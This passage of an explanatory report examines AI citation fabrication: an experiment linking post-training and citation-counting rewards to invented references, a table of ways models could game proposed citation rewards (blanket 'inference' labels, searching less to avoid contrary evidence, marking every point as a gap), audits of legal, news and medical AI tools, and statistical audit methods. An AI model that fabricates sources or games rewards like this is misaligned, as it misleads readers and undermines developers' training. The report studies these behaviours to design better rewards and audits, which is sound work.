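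With all fifteen checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points. The post-trained models behaved almost exactly as before, but the one new base model's fabrication rate rose from 48 to 72 percent when it was asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The rise in post-trained models is therefore the firmer finding, and the fall in base models may not hold generally.

To test whether a careless reward could encourage this behaviour, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, the plausibility of the authors' names, and the plausibility of the journals or courts. It never checked whether a source existed. On answers from a family of models it had not seen in training, it preferred the post-trained version to the base version 86 percent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52 percent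 and nearly all of those pairs were ties, which shows that the preference model was mostly counting citations. No developer used it in training, so the experiment shows that a reward of this kind would favour the models that fabricate more, but not that one has done so.

One important prediction failed. Naboulsi expected the rate of fabrication to rise most steeply for real but little-cited works, where the incentive to invent a reference should be greatest. The rate rose for every kind of question, but not significantly more for little-cited works. With the original twelve checkpoints, the test had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83 percent, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

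The timing of the increase also counts against explaining it by rewards alone. Most of it had already happened by the end of training on example answers, a stage in which the model imitates text and receives no reward. Preference training added less, and the last stage added nothing measurable. The models could have picked up the habit from the examples, or they could have learned to follow instructions before they had any means of finding sources, and so supplied two citations when asked for two.

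Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", because the results fit both reward hacking and plain obedience. Telling them apart would take an experiment that changes only the reward during training.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between them. In a check of 150 citations, the system caught 78 percent of the fabrications, and 78 percent of the citations it called fabricated really were. Naboulsi alone supplied the labels used to judge the system. An answer also counted as fabricated if any one of its citations was, so citing more raised the rate automatically. The results apply to open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters writing without search, so they don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 invent references.

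The result about counting citations still matters for reward design. DeepRubric gives extra credit for citing up to six sources. Only identifiers that match a stored snippet count, so a model gains nothing by inventing them, but it can gain by adding unnecessary citations.

### Turning scholarly practice into rewards

Scholarly citations record several things that a score for whether sources support claims doesn't measure. Training could reward each one separately, but each reward would also give a model something new to exploit.

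| Feature | What would earn the reward | How a model could game it | Data and trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation type | Labelling a claim correctly as a direct statement, an inference or an analogy | Calling everything an inference | *TROVE* has 5,199 labelled sentences, and *GenProve* trains models to supply labels |
| Pinpoint location | Citing a short passage that supports the claim by itself | Citing long passages, or copying their wording | *DR Tulu* rewards support from snippets |
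| Independence | Citing sources with separate origins | Choosing copies whose wording hides their common origin | Zhao, Hao and colleagues trained a model to score it |
| Contrary evidence | Reporting a conflict between documents | Searching less, or adding a feeble objection | The same scoring model covers it |
| Marked gaps | Stating that the documents do not settle a point | Marking every difficult point as a gap | AWA-RL does this for whole answers |

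Developers have already used two of these as training rewards, at least in a basic form. DR Tulu's judge reads the cited snippet rather than the whole page, so the model has to point to the right passage. AWA-RL rewards the equivalent of leaving the entire answer blank. Zhao, Hao and colleagues built their scoring model for independence and contrary evidence to serve as a reward. The rewards for legal signals and for gaps within an answer, described below, are proposals.

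Relation type shows how much depends on the exact points. A page that states a claim outright also supports it by inference, so a lenient grader might accept "inference" in both cases. A model could then use that label for everything and never lose a mark, much as lawyers overuse *see*. One solution is to pay less for a label that is too cautious:

| Label the model chooses | The page states the claim | The claim needs an inference |
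|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 1 | 0 |
| Inference | 0.6 | 1 |

Suppose the model assigns a probability *p* that the page states the claim, and that otherwise an inference is needed. Choosing "direct statement" earns *p* on average, while choosing "inference" earns 0.6*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.4*p*. The model therefore does best by choosing "direct statement" only when *p* is above about 71 percent. Court decisions and law reviews contain many citation signals that could serve as examples, but someone would have to check a sample, because lawyers misuse signals and the rules have changed.

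Reporting contrary evidence is harder to reward because the model controls what it finds. If the judge checks for conflicts only among the documents a report retrieved, a model can avoid them by stopping after the first page that supports its claim. DR Tulu's method partly solves this. The language model that writes new scoring criteria receives the searches from all the attempts at a question, so if one attempt finds a trial in which a drug failed, a new criterion can require every report on that drug to mention it. This works only if at least one attempt finds the trial. The criterion also has to name the trial, or the model could satisfy it by writing that "some experts disagree".

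Rewarding a model for citing independent sources has a similar problem. Detectors that compare wording miss copies that a language model has reworded, and a reward based on such a detector would teach the model to prefer those copies. Rewarding the model for recording where each source got its information, with "unknown" as an acceptable entry, would be safer. The use of "unknown" would need limits, or the model would enter it every time.

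AWA-RL's main lesson for gaps is that the reward should depend on the difficulty of the question. Within a longer answer, the training program could also create gaps deliberately. For example, it could remove the only page that gives the number of people who fell ill in Aldmere and reward the model for reporting that the number is missing. If the page were restored, the same statement would earn no reward. A model that marked every hard point as a gap would then lose half of these rewards.

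CaRR's results also suggest that a model should get credit for these features only when the claim passes the test for support. Otherwise, a correct label and a mention of the opposing view could compensate for a false claim.

Developers can test much of this before they train anything. DeepRubric took 750 reports, replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors, and checked whether the original scored higher than the altered version. It did 93.9 percent of the time under DeepRubric's scoring criteria, which were built from retrieved evidence, and 86.8 percent of the time under criteria that a language model wrote from the question and a search.

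The same test would work for scholarly features. A developer could take a sound answer and make a correct label wrong, replace an independent source with a reworded copy, or delete the sentence that reports a conflict. If the score doesn't fall, the reward cannot teach that feature. The developer should also check that adding filler doesn't raise the score, a test that both citation rewards in the Aldmere example would fail.

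## What audits of AI writing find, and how a fuller audit would work

Published error rates for AI citations range from a small fraction of 1 percent to 72 percent, mainly because auditors have counted different things. Some look for references to works that do not exist, some check whether the cited source supports the claim, and some count an answer as faulty if it contains one serious mistake. Counting by answer usually gives a much higher rate than counting by claim. If 5 percent of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one error.

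### Legal research tools

In early 2024, the companies behind the two main American legal databases sold AI research tools with promises such as "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three of these tools between March and May of that year. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they couldn't later pick the ones that produced errors. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

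| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by its owner's in-house lawyers, matched the hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI mainly because it often failed to give a complete answer. Without a legal database, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

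Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool said the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, when the Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented the rule in *Arturo D.* as good law while citing the decision that overruled it. Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a statement from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system was hiding citations to cases with a red flag. If so, the bad claim would remain, readers would lose their best chance of spotting it, and an audit that checked only citations would miss it.

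Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and only the companies know what their customers ask, so the figures of 17 and 33 percent do not measure how often lawyers get bad answers. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a mistake. The products have also changed since the test, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterward.

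### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits of AI news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", came from real searches. The broadcasters' 271 journalists assessed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

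They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, and without Gemini the overall sourcing figure would have been 18 percent. The sourcing category includes answers that gave no sources at all, so none of these figures is a rate of unsupported claims. The prompts also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users would not do.

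When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer combined several faults. It presented lines from a satirical radio sketch as fact and linked them to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. It also repeated a claim from a Wikipedia page, which attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article, so a reader without a subscription could not find out who had made it.

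The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent.

### Medical answers and research reports

Audits of medical answers often check only the references. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders each asked ChatGPT-5 about the same 70 recommendations on orthopaedic care and collected 2,736 references. ChatGPT-5 fabricated 7.1 percent of them, and only 49.3 percent were correct in every detail. The most common error was a wrong PubMed number, which appeared in 37 percent of references.

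A working link doesn't prove that a cited source exists. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references in reviews of mental-health research. The model gave digital identifiers for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of them led to real but unrelated articles. The fabrication rate was 6 percent for major depression and 28 and 29 percent for two less familiar disorders, so an auditor's choice of topics can change the result almost fivefold.

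A low fabrication rate can also mean that a model has given the reader little to check. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 references were fabricated, but 34 were vague mentions of guidelines. The reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) also tests whether cited works support the claims they are cited for. Three models answered unsolved questions in biomedicine, and nearly all the works they cited existed. A language model then judged 4,649 of these citations. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4 percent of cases, partly supported it in 46.7 percent and did not support it in 15.9 percent. With a different judge, the unsupported share was 10.6 percent. The way the verdicts are summarized can matter as much as the choice of judge.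 If partial support counts as half, the same verdicts give a score of 61 percent instead of 37. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) sensibly uses both an average score and the share of claims with full support.

Revision can undo good sourcing. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that 68 percent of reports had no citations left after Perplexity's Sonar research agent reflected on its draft and revised it. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims when it revised. An auditor therefore has to check the version readers will get.

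### Reference lists in accepted papers

Audits of published papers don't measure AI output directly, because human authors signed the papers and nobody knows which references an AI system supplied. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six natural language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and found non-existent references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the last conference, EMNLP 2025, 3.7 percent of papers had at least one, although the authors and reviewers were specialists in language models. The researchers caution that some authors may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

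Two audits of about 2.5 million papers each produced very different totals for fabricated references. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) found 4,046 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a medical archive, over more than three years. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues) estimated that PubMed Central gained 8,140 in August 2025 alone.

The two studies' methods explain much of the gap between their results. Topaz and colleagues started from each reference's identifier, compared the details with the official record, and called a reference fabricated only if its title was missing from four databases. This approach probably misses fake references with no identifier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured how far the share of titles that matched no database had risen since ChatGPT came out, without classifying individual references. They treated only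 the rise as hallucination, because some titles had always failed to match due to misprints or obscure sources. This catches more fakes, but it would also count failed matches that had some other new cause. Topaz and colleagues' method is better for deciding whether a particular paper has a fake reference, while Zhao, Wang and colleagues' method is better for estimating the size of the problem.

The next table lists which of the five questions about a cited claim each audit addressed. Two rates are comparable only if the audits addressed the same question and counted the same thing, and even then their methods may differ.

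| Audit | What it counted | Questions it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Answers | Support, reliability, and whether the answer was true |
| EBU | Answers | Support, missing sources, and whether the answer was true |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | References | Existence, reference |
| *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* | References | Existence |
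| Hypospadias study | References | Existence, reference |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations | Existence, support |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers | Existence |
| Topaz and colleagues | References and papers | Existence, reference |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | References | Existence |

None of the audits tested whether the model had used the source it cited. Only Magesh and colleagues systematically checked whether a source was still valid, and none counted how many independent origins the cited sources had.

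### A combined procedure

An audit could cover most of these gaps by borrowing from all three scholarly traditions. Auditors would label how each statement relates to its evidence, as textual editors do; test the origin and independence of sources, as historians do; and retrieve every source and check its current standing, as lawyers do.

1. **Split the text into claims.** Include those with no citation, and reword each so that it makes sense alone.
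2. **Draw a random sample.** Do this before opening any source, so that nobody can choose the claims that look suspicious.
3. **Retrieve each source.** Save a dated copy. If the source won't open, record that the claim is unchecked. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a separate label for missing material for this reason.
4. **Find the passage.** Read enough around it to understand it. Goo and colleagues warn that giving a checker only the opening of a passage can inflate the rate of unsupported citations several times over.
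5. **Label the relation and the severity.** The source may state the claim, imply it, offer an analogy, support part of it, contradict it or not mention it. An error is serious if it could change what the reader concludes or does. In medicine, as Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, point out, a bad citation can distort estimates of risk and recommendations for treatment.
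6. **Check standing and independence.** Look for retractions, corrections and overrulings, and trace sources that agree back to their origins.
7. **Search for omitted evidence.** Start with the rest of the cited source and the other documents the system retrieved, then search elsewhere for a fixed time.
8. **Have a second person repeat the work.** That person should not see the first set of labels. The two then discuss their differences, and a third person decides any that remain.
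9. **Publish the record.** It should include each claim, passage and label, and how often the two readers agreed before they talked.

Auditors also have to judge the citation separately from the claim. If the cited page doesn't support a claim but another page does, the claim may be true, but the citation is still bad. *CompareDR* therefore forbids its judge from passing a failed citation because another source supports the claim.

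To establish whether the model used its sources, someone with access to the system has to change the documents and run it again, because reading alone is not enough.

### Five claims about Aldmere

Suppose someone asks an AI system how bad the cholera outbreak of 1849 was in the invented town of Aldmere and what ended it. The system answers:

> The outbreak began in Mill Street (Reed, p. 88). It killed 212 people (Reed, p. 88), and a second source confirms the number (Aldmere history website). Closing the street's pump ended the outbreak within a week (board of health minutes). The town's physician blamed the water (letter to his brother).

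| Claim | What the auditors find | Fault | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It began in Mill Street. | Reed says so, but on page 86. | Citation error | Minor |
| It killed 212 people. | Page 88 gives 212. Reed took the number from a newspaper, which corrected it to 187 a week later. | Corrected source | Serious |
| A second source confirms the number. | The website gives 212 and names Reed as its source. | No independence | Serious |
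| Closing the pump ended it within a week. | The minutes record the closing but not when the outbreak ended. | Quotation error | Serious |
| The physician blamed the water. | The letter says so. The minutes, which the system also had, record that the board's medical officer blamed bad air. | Omitted contrary evidence | Minor |

Only the claim about the pump would fail a support check against all of Reed's book. If the check used only page 88, the claim about Mill Street would also fail, even though Reed supports it elsewhere in the book.

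One auditor might call the last fault serious because the answer hides a disagreement among the town's medical men, while the other might call it minor because the answer attributes the view to one physician, who turned out to be right about cholera. Here they settle on minor and record that they disagreed.

One claim in five fails if the auditors count only lack of support, three in five fail if they count serious faults, and all five fail if they count every fault. The auditors should publish all three figures, since a reader deciding whether to trust the death toll and a developer trying to fix page numbers need to know about different faults.

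### How much a sample can show

If 8 claims fail in a random sample of 100, the best estimate of the system's error rate is 8 percent, but another sample might have had 5 failures or 12. Wilson's formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval:

```
p = 0.08   n = 100   z = 1.96

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
         = (0.0992 ± 0.0565) / 1.0384
         = 4% to 15%
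```

Two systems with 8 and 14 failures out of 100 claims might be equally good, because a sample that small leaves a wide confidence interval around each failure rate. With 80 failures in 1,000 claims, the interval narrows to 6.5 to 9.8 percent.

If an audit samples 100 claims and finds no errors, the real error rate could still be about 3 percent. At that rate, the chance of drawing 100 sound claims in a row is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 percent. For other sample sizes, the equivalent upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims.

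These calculations assume that the claims are independent, but one bad source can spoil several claims in the same answer. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of claims taken from each answer and *r* measures how alike claims from the same answer are. With ten claims from each of ten answers and an *r* of 0.2, the 100 claims give only as much information as about 36 independent ones. The interval around 8 percent then widens to about 3 to 21 percent. Taking one claim from each of 100 answers avoids the problem but requires more searching for sources.

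### Correcting for an unreliable checker

A program can check far more claims than people can, but its mistakes distort the measured rate of faulty claims. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are faulty, and the checker catches 80 percent of the faulty claims (its sensitivity) and passes 90 percent of the sound ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
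| Sound claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The checker reports an error rate of 17 percent when the true rate is 10 percent, and more than half of its flags are false alarms. If the auditor knows the sensitivity and specificity, a standard correction from medical testing recovers the true rate:

```
true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
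          = (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1)
          = 0.07 / 0.70
          = 10%
```

The corrected figure depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the auditor wrongly believed that the specificity was 88 percent, the formula would give 7 percent, and at 92 percent it would give 12.5 percent. The correction also doesn't identify which flags are wrong. Real checkers can be less accurate than this one. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), AI systems judged whether papers they were given nearly matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims of a near match. When the systems checked these claims themselves, they caught 21 of the 26 wrong ones but kept only 9 of the 12 correct ones, a sensitivity of 81 percent and a specificity of 75 percent.

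False alarms outnumber real errors when faults are rare. If only 1 percent of claims were faulty, the checker in the table would flag almost 11 percent. Audits of reference lists have this problem, so people have to confirm the flags. Software flagged 2,950 papers for Sakai and colleagues to inspect, and only 295 had a non-existent reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references were hallucinated.

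It is safer to have people read a random sample of both the flagged claims and the passed ones. In the example above, they would find faults in about 47 percent of the flagged claims and 2.4 percent of the passed ones:

```
true rate = 0.17 × 0.47 + 0.83 × 0.024 = 0.08 + 0.02 = 10%
```

This uses the checker's performance on the text under audit, so the auditor doesn't have to trust a figure from another test. If even that isn't feasible, the auditor should at least tell readers whether the reported fault rate is probably too high or too low, as Naboulsi recommends. The rate will be too low if the checker's errors are mostly missed faults, and too high if they are mostly good citations it rejected.

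### Cost and missing sources

If two readers each spend half an hour on a claim, checking a sample of 100 claims takes 100 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. No ordinary reader would do this, but it is a small amount of work for a company whose system writes millions of answers. The work doesn't grow with the amount of text, because a random sample of 100 gives about as precise an estimate for a billion claims as for ten thousand. Auditors can save time by having software look up references and match quotations, and by using a second reader only for claims that need judgement.

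Paywalls and dead links leave some claims unchecked. Suppose the auditors can open the sources for only 85 of 100 claims, and 8 of those fail:

| Assumption about the other 15 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All are sound | 8% |
| They fail as often as the rest | 9.4% |
| All are faulty | 23% |

The middle figure may be wrong, because sources that are hard to open, such as the forums that blocked Seo and colleagues' software, can differ from the others. Auditors should publish the whole range and buy access to paywalled sources where they can. They should also report how many sources an ordinary reader could not open, because that reader cannot verify the claims that cite them.

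Web pages also change, so a claim that matched its source when the system wrote it may not match now, or an editor may since have corrected the page to agree with the claim. The best protection is for the system to save the passage it relied on, with the date. An auditor can then judge the citation by the saved passage and report separately whether the live page still matches it. The EBU similarly told its journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

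The systems change as well. Between the EBU's test in June 2025 and its report in October, the free version of ChatGPT moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. Auditors need to name the version they tested and repeat the audit with new questions after major updates. Magesh and colleagues warn that a company can fix the particular errors found in a published test without fixing their cause.

### Who should run the audit

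The company that makes the system is best placed to audit it, because it has users' real questions, the logs and the pages the system opened, and can alter documents to test whether the model uses them. It also has the most to lose from a bad result. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to Westlaw's tool, and granted it only after they had published their first results on other tools.

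Outside auditors can have interests too. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and reported 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) makes clear that GPTZero sells the detection tool it used. The EBU's members compete with AI assistants for readers, and the EBU used its findings to call for regulation. These interests don't make either audit wrong. GPTZero published every reference it flagged, so anyone can look them up, and the EBU hid the assistants' names from its journalists. But an auditor with no stake would be easier to believe, particularly on judgements such as what counts as a significant fault.

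The company could reasonably supply the logs and saved passages, while an independent auditor draws the sample, hires the readers and publishes the results without needing the company's approval. Because users' questions are often private, the auditor might sometimes have to publish reworded claims and let a second auditor inspect the originals.

Someone also has to act on what the audit finds. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his team had flagged were still in the literature uncorrected. Before the audit starts, the auditor and the company should therefore agree on who will correct the faults and by when.
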